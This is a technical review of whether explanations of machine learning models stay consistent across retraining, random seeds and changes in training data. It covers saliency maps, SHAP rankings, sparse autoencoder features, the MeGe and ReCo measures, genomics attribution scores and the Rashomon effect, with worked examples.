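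In *Two Black Boxes, One Solver*, Afifi (2026) directly compares agreement on individual locations with agreement on broader groups of inputs. The networks plan delivery routes for 50 customers, and the gradient scores how much each customer's data influenced the choice of the next stop. Afifi trained six designs with four seeds each. In every design, two networks trained with different seeds agreed on the most influential location only about half the time. When Afifi grouped the inputs into four families, including time windows and vehicle capacity, agreement on the most influential family ranged from 63 to 99 percent.

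Some of that gain comes from having fewer options. Two networks that picked at random would agree on one of 50 locations 2 percent of the time, but on one of four families 25 percent of the time. Subtracting chance agreement and dividing by the largest possible excess over chance corrects for this. In the design with the lowest family agreement, the correction reduces family agreement from 0.63 to (0.63 − 0.25)/0.75, or about 0.5, and location agreement from 0.52 to about 0.5, so the coarse explanation was no more repeatable than the fine one. In the best design, family agreement falls only from 0.99 to 0.98, which is a real improvement unless one family dominates nearly every decision, since chance agreement would then be much higher.

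Afifi's lower figures come from networks that could choose infeasible routes during training and learned the constraints from penalties. These networks based their decisions on more kinds of information, so it was less certain which family would rank highest.

With tabular data, agreement between seeds depends on which part of the ranking is compared. *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification* (2026) trained models to predict how companies ship their goods and compared SHAP rankings of 47 features over 190 pairs of seeds. Overlap is again the number of features on both lists divided by the number on either list.

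| Model | Rank correlation, all features | Overlap of top five |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 0.92 | not given |
| Tree ensembles | 0.76 to 0.79 | 0.76 to 0.80 |
| Neural network | not given | 0.38 |

The full rankings of the tree ensembles varied mainly because many features had almost no importance, so noise determined their order. A user can safely ignore that part of the list. The neural network's result is more worrying, because an overlap of 0.38 means that two networks typically shared only two or three of their top five features.

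The same features can also inflate a correlation. In the freight study, rankings averaged over seeds had correlations of between 0.83 and 0.98 across different types of model, largely because most features hardly mattered in any of them. The models still differed substantially in which features mattered most. The black pixels of MNIST had a similar effect on the weight-randomisation test.

Fine-grained rankings can also be stable across seeds. In *Interpretable Machine Learning for Football Performance Analysis* (2026), the SHAP rankings for elite football had an average rank correlation across seeds of 0.99 for random forests and 0.91 for neural networks. These rankings summarise importance over a whole dataset, which averages out much of the noise in individual explanations.

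A block large enough to give a repeatable score may be too large to show that a network relies on a small metal token in the corner of an X-ray.

### Retraining sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders, which are used to find features in language models, raise a similar issue. Researchers retrain only the autoencoder and keep the language model fixed, so any disagreement between runs is noise in the autoencoder.

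Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two autoencoders on the same data in the same order, but with different random starting weights. The features have no fixed order, so Paulo and Belrose paired them across the autoencoders with an algorithm that maximizes average similarity. Each feature has one vector that detects it and another that writes it back into the model's activity. They counted a feature as shared if both vectors were matched to the same feature in the other autoencoder, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. The two autoencoders shared 42 percent of their features on Pythia 160M, a small language model, and 30 percent on the much larger Llama 3 8B.

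Even with nine autoencoders, about 35 percent of the features in any one of them appeared in none of the others. Many of these features had clear meanings; one, for example, responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases. A single autoencoder therefore misses many features that a person would find sensible. Paulo and Belrose advise treating its features as a useful way to divide up the model's activity, not as a complete list of what the model uses.

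Earlier, *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) had reported that its training runs were robust to the seed. Paulo and Belrose point out that such results came from smaller autoencoders with a different activation function, and autoencoder size seems to matter a great deal. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) used an autoencoder with only 15 features, and *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) compared three larger sizes.

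| Source | Features in the autoencoder | Share matched across seeds |
|---|---|---|
| *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* | 15 | 93% |
| *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* | 512 | 92% |
| *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* | 4,096 | 87% |
| *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* | 32,768 | 54% |
| Paulo and Belrose, Pythia 160M | 32,768 | 42% |
| Paulo and Belrose, Llama 3 8B | about 131,000 | 30% |

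The models differ between the studies, but the trend also holds within *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. Factors other than size also matter. *Position* (2025), which argues that researchers should routinely report consistency across runs, reached an average similarity of about 0.80 on language models by carefully choosing the design and training. By contrast, *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) found an average best match of 0.237 between runs, compared with 0.214 for random features.

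Two sets of features may represent the same activity even when their individual features don't match. Suppose one autoencoder has the features (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another has (2, 2, −1)/3, (−1, 2, 2)/3 and (2, −1, 2)/3. The highest cosine similarity between a feature of the first and a feature of the second is 2/3, so none match at a threshold of 0.7. Yet both sets span the same three-dimensional space and can represent the same activity.

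In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2, an early language model, changing only the starting weights. About 52 percent of the features reappeared in at least 95 percent of the other runs, and about 10 percent reappeared in at most 5 percent of them. The unstable features from different runs nevertheless occupied much the same part of the space. In an artificial dataset with known features, the autoencoders recovered independent features almost perfectly, but when several features shared a two-dimensional plane, different runs divided the plane differently. Gerasimov and colleagues caution that shared planes may not explain every unstable feature in a real model.

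Removing the unstable features harmed both the reconstruction of GPT-2's activity and the model's next-word predictions much less than removing a quarter as many stable ones. The unstable features tended to respond to superficial patterns such as punctuation and word fragments. Longer training reduced their number at first, but about 8 percent of the features were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

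Gerasimov and colleagues then trained autoencoders on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights. Automatic descriptions of the autoencoders' features could still score well, as Heap and colleagues had found for the Pythia models, but the share of features that were stable across seeds fell sharply. In this case, comparing seeds revealed a lack of learning that was not evident from the descriptions.

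## Whether explanations carry over between training samples

Retraining a network after replacing part of its training data can show whether it picked up quirks of the particular examples it saw, which retraining on the same data with a new random seed cannot. Changes in the data matter in practice because organisations retrain their models as new data arrive. Meyer, Ley and colleagues warn in *On Minimizing the Impact of Dataset Shifts on Actionable Explanations* that retraining may invalidate explanations people have already received.

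The idea comes from learning theory, where it helps to predict whether a model will do as well on new data as on its training data. Bousquet and Elisseeff (2002), in *Stability and Generalization*, study how much a model changes when its training set loses one example or has one replaced. Write $A_S$ for the model that an algorithm A produces from training set S, $S^{\setminus i}$ for the same set without its i-th example zᵢ, and ℓ for the loss, meaning the error on one example. One of their definitions requires that, for every i,

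$$\mathbb{E}_S\left[\,|\ell(A_S, z_i) - \ell(A_{S^{\setminus i}}, z_i)|\,\right] \le \beta$$

On average, leaving an example out of training may change the loss on that example by at most β. Under this definition, an algorithm is stable if β shrinks in proportion to 1/m as the number of examples m grows.

A program could memorise the label of every MNIST training image and guess at random on all other images. Its error on an image would be 0 if the image was in the training set and 0.9 on average if it was not. More training data would not change this, so β would stay at 0.9. Bousquet and Elisseeff also show that the expected gap between the error on new data and the error on the training data equals the expected drop in loss on an example when it is swapped into the training set. For the memorising program, both are 0.9. If a program has instead learned what a 7 looks like, removing one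 7 from its training set barely changes its predictions.

Fel, Vigouroux and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is your Explanation?*, apply this reasoning to saliency maps. If a network classifies an image by a general pattern, such as the black patches around a panda's eyes, its map for that image should look much the same whether or not the image was in the training set. This argument is an analogy, because the mathematics links a stable loss to accuracy on new data, and no similar result links stable maps to the use of a general pattern.

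### With and without the image

Training a new network for each image left out would take far too long, so Fel and colleagues remove images in blocks. They divide the data at random into k equal parts and train k networks, each on all but one part. With k = 5, network 1 trains on parts 2 to 5, network 2 on parts 1, 3, 4 and 5, and so on. The networks need to be about equally accurate.

For an image in part 1, they then compare the map from network 1, which was not trained on that image, with the map from each of the other four networks, which were. If both networks had trained on the image, their maps might agree only because both had overfitted to it. They always compare maps of the same image, since maps of two different pandas can differ just because the animals stand in different places.

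Each comparison gives a distance d between two maps. Fel and colleagues sort the distances by whether the networks classified the image correctly:

| Network that did not see the image | Network that saw it | Where the distance goes |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | S⁼ |
| Right | Wrong | S^≠ |
| Wrong | Right | S^≠ |
| Wrong | Wrong | Discarded |

With k = 5 parts, any two networks share three quarters of their training data, and with k = 10 they share eight ninths, so a larger k makes the test easier. With k = 2 there is no overlap, but each network trains on only half the data.

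Training noise also affects the comparison. Bousquet and Elisseeff assume that the training algorithm is deterministic and unaffected by the order of the examples, and Fel and colleagues also treat training as deterministic. Ordinary network training is random and depends on the order of the examples, and Woerl and colleagues found large differences between gradient maps even when the data stayed the same. Some of the distance between two of the k networks, perhaps most of it for gradient maps, may therefore come from training noise rather than the missing images. Comparing networks trained on the same parts with different seeds would give a baseline for this noise.

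### MeGe and ReCo

Mean generalisability, or MeGe, uses only the images that both networks classified correctly. It turns their average distance into a similarity score:

$$\text{MeGe} = \frac{1}{1 + \text{mean of } S^{=}}$$

Identical maps give a MeGe of 1. A method that returns a copy of the image also scores 1, because the copy is the same for every network.

Relative consistency (ReCo) detects this. A method scores higher if it gives similar maps when both networks are right and different maps when only one is. Fel and colleagues base the measure on the logical principle that a statement and its negation cannot both be true. They argue that if two networks give contradictory answers for the same image, the same evidence should not be able to explain both. Requiring the maps to agree in such cases would favor methods that hide why the networks disagree.

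ReCo looks for a threshold γ that separates the two sets of distances:

$$\text{ReCo} = \max_\gamma\left[\text{TPR}(\gamma) + \text{TNR}(\gamma) - 1\right]$$

Under the usual definitions, TPR is the share of S⁼ at or below γ and TNR is the share of S^≠ above γ. A score of 1 means some threshold separates the two sets perfectly.

Suppose nine images give one distance each. Both networks are right on five of them, with distances of 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. Only one network is right on three others, with distances of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. Both are wrong on the ninth, which drops out. The mean of S⁼ is 0.26, so MeGe is 1/1.26, or 0.79. For ReCo, the main candidates are:

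| Threshold γ | Share of S⁼ at or below γ | Share of S^≠ above γ | Sum minus 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| 0.3 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| 0.4 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.47 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 0.6 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

ReCo is therefore 0.80. An explanation that just copied the image would have a distance of zero every time, so no threshold could separate the distances, and its ReCo would be 0 despite its perfect MeGe.

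The paper prints different formulas for the two rates. Its TPR is the share of all distances up to γ that belong to S⁼, and its TNR is the share of all distances above γ that belong to S^≠. In the example, these formulas move the best threshold to 0.5 and give a similar score of 0.83, but the difference can be much larger. Suppose S⁼ has 90 distances and S^≠ has ten, and that one of the ten is the largest of all while the other nine are the smallest. The maps then do nearly the opposite of what they should. The usual rates give a ReCo of 0.10, but the printed ones give 0.91. The usual rates are therefore the better choice for reimplementing the measure.

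The principle behind ReCo is also open to question. Suppose two linear models compute the same score, S = 3x₁ − 2x₂ + 0.5x₃, but one answers "yes" above 0.7 and the other above 0.9. They give different answers for an input that scores 0.8, yet the gradient (3, −2, 0.5) is correct for both. ReCo would lower the gradient's rating for this, and COSE has the same weakness.

Neither measure can detect a shortcut that is present throughout the dataset. The metal token in the chest X-rays would appear in all k parts, so every network would learn it and the maps would consistently highlight it.

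### What Fel and colleagues found

Fel and colleagues used CIFAR-10, Fashion-MNIST, 50 classes of ImageNet, and EuroSAT, a set of 27,000 satellite images. They trained ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet and versions of ResNet-18 on the other three datasets. Average accuracy ranged from 78 percent on CIFAR-10 to 95 percent on EuroSAT. Two of their seven explanation methods have not come up earlier in this report. Grad-CAM++ refines Grad-CAM by weighting the feature maps differently. RISE hides random parts of the image thousands of times and averages the masks, giving more weight to those that left the class score high.

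The last column of this table for CIFAR-10 comes from a 1-Lipschitz network. The faithfulness scores use Bhatt and colleagues' measure.

| Method | Faithfulness | MeGe | ReCo | ReCo, 1-Lipschitz network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.23 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.81 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.31 | 0.46 | 0.15 | 0.90 |
| Gradient times input | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.09 | 0.50 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.11 | 0.58 | 0.11 | 0.60 |
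| RISE | 0.84 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.84 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.91 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.49 | 0.24 |

Integrated Gradients and gradient times input have a higher MeGe than the gradient but a lower ReCo. Fel and colleagues suspect that multiplying by the input makes the maps look alike, as Sundararajan and Taly found in the weight-randomisation test. On ImageNet, RISE scored best on both measures, with a MeGe of 0.66 and a ReCo of 0.59.

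The paper defines the distance as one minus the absolute rank correlation. This distance cannot exceed 1, so MeGe should never fall below 0.5, but the gradient's score of 0.45 implies an average distance of 1.22. The experiments presumably used a different scaling, so the MeGe scores are useful for comparing methods but not for judging how similar two maps were.

To test whether the measures respond to learning, Fel and colleagues either added random noise to 5, 10 or 30 percent of the networks' weights or trained the networks with the same percentages of wrong labels. MeGe and ReCo fell as these percentages increased, while on ImageNet the faithfulness scores hardly changed. The researchers conclude that faithfulness is necessary but not sufficient, since a map can accurately show what a network relies on even when that evidence is haphazard.

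That conclusion is sound, but it follows from the definition of faithfulness and didn't need an experiment. The noise result is also less informative than it looks, because adding separate random noise to each network makes the networks differ, so their maps would become less similar whether or not the original networks had learned anything general. The test with wrong labels is a better check. For ordinary networks, the table shows little sign that ReCo and faithfulness rank methods differently, since the three most faithful methods also have the three highest ReCo scores.

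Those three methods also produce coarse, smooth maps (RISE because it builds its masks on a small grid), so part of their lead may again come from a lack of fine detail.

### 1-Lipschitz networks

The largest improvement came from changing the network. In a 1-Lipschitz network, the scores for two inputs can't differ by more than the distance between them, so the gradient can't be longer than 1. Fel and colleagues trained such networks on CIFAR-10 to about the same accuracy as the ResNets. ReCo and MeGe both rose for every method except Grad-CAM++, and ReCo for the gradient went from 0.15 to 0.81.

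The constraint may not account for the whole difference. The 1-Lipschitz networks had only three convolutional layers and a final dense layer, whereas a ResNet-18 has 18 layers. Woerl and colleagues found that deeper networks have noisier gradients, so a small network without the constraint might have shown part of the same improvement. A fair comparison would use the same architecture with and without the constraint.

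Serrurier, Mamalet and colleagues (2022), in *On the explainable properties of 1-Lipschitz Neural Networks*, note that the earlier result was limited to measures that Fel and colleagues had proposed. (Fel is an author of both papers.) Serrurier and colleagues trained 1-Lipschitz networks with a loss from optimal transport, the theory of the most efficient way to move one distribution onto another. The networks' gradient maps had little noise, scored well on several standard measures of explanation quality and matched the image regions people consider important on ImageNet. They also proved that, for a network that minimises this loss perfectly, the gradient at an image points towards the image's counterpart in the other class. That counterpart depends on the two classes and not on the seed, which would be a good reason to expect similar gradients from different training samples, but the proof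 covers only the ideal network.

### Choosing between equally accurate genomics networks

Biologists train networks to predict the function of a stretch of DNA from its sequence, such as whether proteins bind to it. They use attribution maps to find motifs, the short patterns of DNA letters to which those proteins attach. If several networks predict equally well but highlight different letters, biologists can't use accuracy to decide which maps to trust. Majdandzic, Rajesh and colleagues, in *Selecting deep neural networks that yield consistent attribution-based interpretations for genomics*, propose choosing the network whose maps are most consistent from one sequence to the next. A real motif should recur in many sequences, while noise should fall on different letters each time.

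Unlike the procedure of Fel and colleagues, this one compares maps for different inputs from a single network, without retraining. The comparison is difficult with images because objects vary in position and shape. A motif's position also varies, but its letters stay much the same, so the researchers can ignore position and count the letters.

Their k-mer score works as follows. For each sequence, they keep the positions whose attribution scores are in the top 10 percent and add two letters to the end of each run. They count every six-letter word in the remaining fragments, over all sequences, to get the word frequencies P. The frequencies of the same words in the full sequences are Q. The score is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets of frequencies are the same:

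$$\text{KL} = \sum_w P(w)\,\ln\frac{P(w)}{Q(w)}$$

Suppose there are four words, each making up a quarter of the full sequences. If a network's important fragments contain them in the proportions 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the divergence is 0.45. If the proportions are 0.3, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.2, the divergence is 0.01, because the important fragments favor no word much more than the full sequences do.

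The other score, k-attr-mean, uses the attribution values themselves. Each position has four of them, one per DNA letter, and after a correction they add up to zero, so three numbers describe them. Averaging these numbers over three neighbouring positions gives a vector whose direction shows which letters matter there. A network that has learned definite motifs produces vectors that cluster in a few directions. The score is the divergence between the distribution of directions and a blurred copy of it.

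Majdandzic and colleagues validated both scores on 20,000 artificial sequences in which they had planted the motifs. They trained 390 networks with different designs, training methods and starting weights, and kept the 327 that were highly accurate. For each network, they divided the average attribution score at the planted motifs by the average of the ten highest scores elsewhere. Accuracy did not predict this ratio. For example, two designs with the same average accuracy had ratios of 0.83 and 2.79.

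They report that both consistency scores follow the ratio in general and that k-attr-mean does so more sensitively. The paper lists averages for 26 designs, half with ReLU in the first layer and half with an exponential function, which earlier work had found to give clearer maps. Rank correlations calculated from those averages complicate the picture:

| Designs | k-mer score and ratio | k-attr-mean score and ratio |
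|---|---|---|
| All 26 | 0.40 | 0.78 |
| 13 with ReLU | 0.72 | 0.01 |
| 13 with the exponential function | 0.14 | 0.45 |

Much of the success of k-attr-mean comes from distinguishing the two kinds of first layer, and a developer already knows which kind a network has. Among the ReLU designs, it was unrelated to the quality of the maps, and the simpler k-mer score did much better. Thirteen averages is a small sample, and the individual networks may show a clearer trend.

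The researchers then applied the scores to 26 existing networks that predict which parts of the genome are accessible in human cells, a task where the true motifs are unknown. The network with the best predictions had a correlation of 0.686 with the measurements and a k-attr-mean score of 0.26, while the most consistent one had a correlation of 0.557 and a score of 0.61. For three networks with similar accuracy, the maps with higher scores appeared by eye to show known motifs more clearly.

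Majdandzic and colleagues acknowledge that a network that has learned a few motifs well may score higher than one that has learned many. Each score also comes from a single network, so two networks could both score highly after learning different motifs. Comparing retrained networks would reveal this difference.

### What the distances assume

The distance that Fel and colleagues use depends only on the ranking of the pixels and ignores the sign of the correlation, so a map and its exact opposite have a distance of zero. Such reversals are probably rare in practice, and small shifts are a more realistic problem. If two networks highlight thin lines one pixel apart, the lines share no pixels, and the distance between the maps is about as large as it would be for two unrelated marks.

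Fel and colleagues compared six candidate distances. They moved a bright spot across an empty image and added increasing noise to another, and checked that the distance grew each time. All six passed, so there was little reason to prefer one based on these checks. Fel and colleagues chose rank correlation mainly to stay consistent with earlier work. One alternative, the Wasserstein distance, measures how far the brightness in one map would have to move to produce the other. It suits shifted lines better but was slow to compute.

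*Consolidating Explanation Stability Metrics* compares explanations of individual words across training runs. It finds that correlation handles some awkward cases better than a signal-to-noise ratio but misses absolute differences in relevance.

ReCo discards the sizes of the distances. If every distance in S⁼ were 0.100 and every distance in S^≠ were 0.101, ReCo would be 1, although the maps differed by almost the same amount whether or not the networks agreed. MeGe would show that the maps were similar but not that the gap between the two sets was tiny, so a reader needs to see both distributions as well as the scores. deel-ai's API documentation for Xplique, a software toolbox for explanation methods, lists MeGe but not ReCo, so some users will see only one of the scores.

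The genomics scores are based on the assumption that important positions form recognisable words. The k-mer score uses a tenth of the positions from every map, even if all the map's values are close to zero. It also treats two words that differ by a single letter as unrelated, although proteins often tolerate such a difference. If a network has correctly learned a flexible motif, its counts are therefore spread over many words, and it may look less consistent than a network that has learned a rigid version.

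## Whether two accurate models should have the same explanation

An explanation method scores badly on a retraining test when it gives different maps for networks that do the task equally well. This scoring rests on an argument in three steps:

1. Models with the same training data, the same design and the same accuracy have learned the same thing.
2. An explanation reports what a model has learned.
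3. The explanations of such models should therefore match, and a mismatch counts against the explanation method.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true. The first is often false, and the second depends on why the user wants the explanation.

### Equal accuracy from different features

Two equally accurate models can make different predictions. Watson and colleagues' chest X-ray networks were about 76 percent accurate, so each was wrong on about 24 percent of the images. If two of them were never wrong on the same image, they would disagree on about 48 percent of the images. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) describes a measure of such disagreement called ambiguity, which is the share of examples on which at least two models from an equally accurate group make different predictions.

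Models that agree on every prediction may still rely on different features. The Rashomon effect, named after Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film, is the existence of many different but equally good models for one task. Leo Breiman brought the term into modelling in 2001, according to *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025). *Rashomon in the Streets* (2025) adds that Breiman's original work highlighted how much a feature's importance varied between such models.

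The Rashomon set contains every model whose error L is within a small tolerance ε of the best model f*:

$$\{f : L(f) \le L(f^*) + \epsilon\}$$

The set of equally accurate models depends on which kinds of model are considered, and for neural networks nobody can list all its members. Algorithms can compute or estimate the set for decision trees and a few other models of tabular data, and *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks* (2025) presents the first approximation for computer vision. Retraining a network with 10 or 30 seeds samples only the models that one training procedure tends to reach. Even if all of those models agree, other equally accurate models may use different features.

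*From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024) compared the explanations of the ten best models for each of 81 datasets. In one case, a feature ranked first out of 20 for one model and eleventh for another with nearly identical accuracy. Comparing explanations cannot by itself establish that the models used different features, because the explanation method might be at fault. Models simple enough to read directly avoid this problem.

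### Two identical pixels

Suppose two pixels have the same brightness as each other in every image, and the correct score is twice that brightness. Here are three models that get it right, with their explanations for an image in which both pixels are 0.8:

| Model | Score | Gradient | Gradient times input | Score with pixel 1 covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 2x₁ | 1.6 | (2, 0) | (1.6, 0) | 0 |
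| B: 2x₂ | 1.6 | (0, 2) | (0, 1.6) | 1.6 |
| C: x₁ + x₂ | 1.6 | (1, 1) | (0.8, 0.8) | 0.8 |

Models A and B give the same score for every image in the data, so no accuracy test can distinguish them. Their maps differ, and each is correct for its own model. Covering pixel 1 reduces A's score to zero but doesn't change B's. A method that gave A and B the same map would be wrong about at least one of them.

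Ordinary training can produce differences like these. Because the two pixels are equal in every training image, each step of plain gradient descent changes both weights by the same amount, so the difference between them stays the same. If the weights start at 0.3 and −0.1, they end at 1.2 and 0.8. If they start at −0.5 and 0.4, they end at 0.55 and 1.45. The weights sum to 2 in both cases because the data determine the sum, but which pixel gets the larger weight depends on the starting weights, which the random seed sets.

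Exact duplicates are rare, but near-duplicates behave similarly. Moving an amount d of weight from one pixel to the other changes the score by d(x₂ − x₁). If each pixel has a variance of 1, their correlation is ρ, and the original model was the best linear one, the mean squared error rises by 2d²(1 − ρ). Moving half a unit of weight raises the error by 0.5 if the pixels are uncorrelated, but by only 0.01 if their correlation is 0.98.

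In *Evaluation of Interpretability Methods*, Christoph Molnar calls consistency between models "somewhat tricky". If two models use different features to reach similar predictions, he argues, their explanations have to differ, so high consistency is undesirable. He wants the explanations to agree only if the models rely on similar relationships. This rule is hard to apply because users would have to know what the models rely on, which is what they wanted to learn from the explanations.

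Comparing how the models respond to altered images partly solves this problem. If A and B respond differently when only pixel 1 changes, their maps should differ. If two models respond identically to every change tested but their maps still differ, the explanation method is the most likely cause. Similarly, when Sundararajan and colleagues designed Integrated Gradients, they required identical attributions only for networks that give the same output for every possible input, a far stronger condition than equal accuracy.

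Nauta and Seifert (2023), in *The Co-12 Recipe for Evaluating Interpretable Part-Prototype Image Classifiers*, are more favourable to consistency. They review classifiers that assign an image to a class based on the learned parts, such as a car tyre, detected in it. Nauta and Seifert list agreement between models with different starting weights or differently shuffled training data as one property of a good explanation, partly because it helps other researchers replicate an experiment.

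In these classifiers, however, the explanation is the model's own decision process. Nauta and Seifert therefore consider it correct by design, apart from the way it displays the learned parts as image patches. If two training runs learn different parts, the explanations differ because the models do, and a low consistency score reflects variation in training. Nauta and Seifert add that careful programming can remove most of the randomness, although it may slow the computation considerably. With the identical pixels, training would then produce the same one of the possible models every time, but there would be no reason to prefer that model to the others.

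Dembinsky and colleagues' definition of consistency covers only repeated evaluations, so it leaves out agreement between models. But the largest group of tests in their review, with 119 references, relies on a similar premise. In these tests, researchers compare explanations with a known answer, such as the object that determines the label in an artificial dataset, and assume that an accurate model must have used the intended features. If the intended feature were pixel 1, model B would have perfect accuracy, but the test would count its correct map as an error.

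### Explaining one model or explaining the task

The second premise, that an explanation reflects what a model has learned, is ambiguous. "What a model has learned" could mean everything one particular network learned, including accidents of training, or only what any good network would learn from the data.

Someone debugging a network also needs to know what it learned by accident of its training run, as Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola accept. Suppose a camera fault makes pixel 1 read zero. Model A's score drops to zero, while B's stays at 1.6. The owner of A needs the map (1.6, 0), even if another training run would have given a different one.

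Someone studying the task wants to know where the useful information is. A's map is misleading for this purpose, because it suggests that pixel 2 contains none. In all three models, the two pixels together contribute 1.6.

Re Depaolini and Hasson used explanations in this second way in *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*. They wanted to know which visual cues make AI-generated images look authentic to people. They kept six pretrained networks fixed and trained only a small predictor on top of each, using 25 people's ratings of 1,367 images. They then asked whether the models' maps were consistent enough to suggest what people look at.

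Their data contained a real case like that of the identical pixels. People's ratings of authenticity correlated at 0.84 with their ratings of image quality, so a model could predict authenticity by tracking quality. The two VGG networks mainly did this, and their predictions correlated at 0.54 and 0.56 with the authenticity ratings. EfficientNetB3, which did not rely on quality in the same way, reached only 0.50. How well a network predicted the ratings therefore did not show which of the two properties it had learned.

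Among the other accurate networks, maps were mostly similar across seeds of the same architecture but agreed only weakly across architectures. Seed noise is unlikely to explain the weak agreement, because Re Depaolini and Hasson first averaged ten maps for each architecture. They conclude that such maps are weak evidence of how people make these judgements.

Their results also suggest that someone studying the task cannot rely on agreement across seeds alone. The pretrained part of each network was identical in every run, which probably accounts for much of the agreement. ResNet152's predictions had an average correlation of 0.91 between runs, as high as any architecture's, yet its prediction error was the largest. A pattern that recurs across seeds may come from the architecture instead of the task, so comparisons should also include different architectures.

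### The assumptions behind tests of faithfulness

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) reviewed how researchers test whether explanations of language-processing models are faithful, and found three assumptions behind the tests.

| Assumption | Content | Typical use |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning | A method is unfaithful if it explains two such models differently |
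| Prediction | A model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar | A method is unfaithful if it gives different explanations for similar inputs and outputs |
| Linearity | Some parts of the input matter more than others, and their contributions are independent | Removing the parts with the highest scores should change the decision |

Retraining tests rely on a looser form of the model assumption, because the networks only need to be about equally accurate. Jacovi and Goldberg describe Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's test as a direct consequence of the prediction assumption. They present the assumptions as the field's working definitions of faithfulness and leave the validity of these assumptions to later work.

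Models A and B are a counterexample to the model assumption if "the same predictions" means the same predictions on the available data. They give different scores when the pixels differ, so they are not a counterexample if the assumption requires agreement on every possible input. Retrained networks do not meet that requirement, so the assumption would then no longer support a retraining test.

The linearity assumption can also fail when the two pixels are identical. A fourth model scores an image as twice the brightness of the brighter pixel. Covering either pixel leaves the score at 1.6, but covering both reduces it to zero. Removing one pixel at a time would suggest that neither matters, although together they determine the whole score.

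Jacovi and Goldberg argue that researchers gain little by finding more counterexamples to show that a method is unfaithful. An explanation simplifies the model and so loses information, so it will always fail to match the model on some inputs. They would rather measure how faithful a method is for a given model, task or region of inputs, and ask whether that is good enough for the purpose. For retraining, this would mean reporting how much the maps differ and for which images, rather than rejecting a method because the maps differ for a few images.

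### The Attribution Impossibility

For strongly correlated features, no single ranking can satisfy both the person debugging one model and the person studying the task. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads prove a result of this kind in *The Attribution Impossibility*, and they verified the proof with Lean, a program that checks each logical step. They consider rankings of features by their importance in a model and define three properties:

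- A ranking is faithful to a model if it puts feature j above feature k whenever the model's attribution score for j is higher.
- A ranking is stable if it is the same for every model.
- A ranking is complete if it puts one feature above the other in every pair, without ties.

In the proof for the identical pixels, model A gives pixel 1 an importance of 2 and pixel 2 an importance of 0, and model B does the reverse. A complete ranking has to put one of the pixels first, say pixel 1. If the ranking is stable, it also puts pixel 1 first for model B. But a ranking that is faithful to B puts pixel 2 first, which is a contradiction. Putting pixel 2 first leads to the same contradiction with model A, so no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete.

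The proof needs only one condition, which Caraker and colleagues call the Rashomon property. For any two features in a correlated group, some model must rank the first higher and another must rank the second higher. They show that the property holds when the features are interchangeable in the data, training is random and has no built-in bias towards either feature, and swapping the features in any permitted model gives another permitted model. It may not hold if the features are uncorrelated, if training always produces the same model, or if the algorithm is biased towards certain features.

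Faithfulness is defined more narrowly here than elsewhere in the debate, since it requires the ranking to match the attribution scores but does not require the scores to be correct. A method that copies the image gives the same scores for every model, so the Rashomon property does not hold, and the method's ranking can be faithful, stable and complete in this sense. The theorem therefore cannot be used to tell good explanation methods from useless ones.

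The order of two strongly correlated features is unstable across models only if the features are also similarly important. If the gap in their importance has a mean of Δ and a standard deviation of σ across models, the share of models that reverse the usual order is approximately Φ(−Δ/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This share is 50 percent when the mean gap is zero, 16 percent when it is one standard deviation and 2 percent when it is two.

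Caraker and colleagues tested this on the Wisconsin breast cancer dataset, which has 569 samples and 30 features. The worst perimeter and worst area, with a correlation of 0.98, changed order 48 percent of the time. The mean area and mean number of concave points, with a correlation of 0.82, changed order only 2 percent of the time because one was clearly more important. In a dataset of loans, none of the three correlated pairs of features had an unstable order.

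### How often the order changed

Caraker and colleagues trained 50 gradient-boosted models on the breast cancer data. Each model is a sequence of decision trees in which each tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones. They ranked the features by average absolute SHAP score and called any of the 435 possible pairs of features unstable if its order flipped more than 10 percent of the time.

| Training and test sets | Unstable pairs | Share |
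|---|---|---|
| Fixed, only the seed changes | 102 | 23% |
| New split for each seed | 162 | 37% |

They conclude that randomness in the models accounts for about 63 percent of the instability (102 of 162 pairs). The other 60 pairs may be due to changes in the training data as well as in the test sets.

A further experiment kept the seed fixed and trained each model on a different 80 percent of the data. This produced 45 unstable pairs, compared with 67 when only the seed changed. By this count, changing the data had a smaller effect than changing the seed, although Caraker and colleagues describe it as comparable or greater. The 23 percent figure is also not a fixed property of the dataset, since changing only the seed produced 102 unstable pairs in one experiment and 67 in another.

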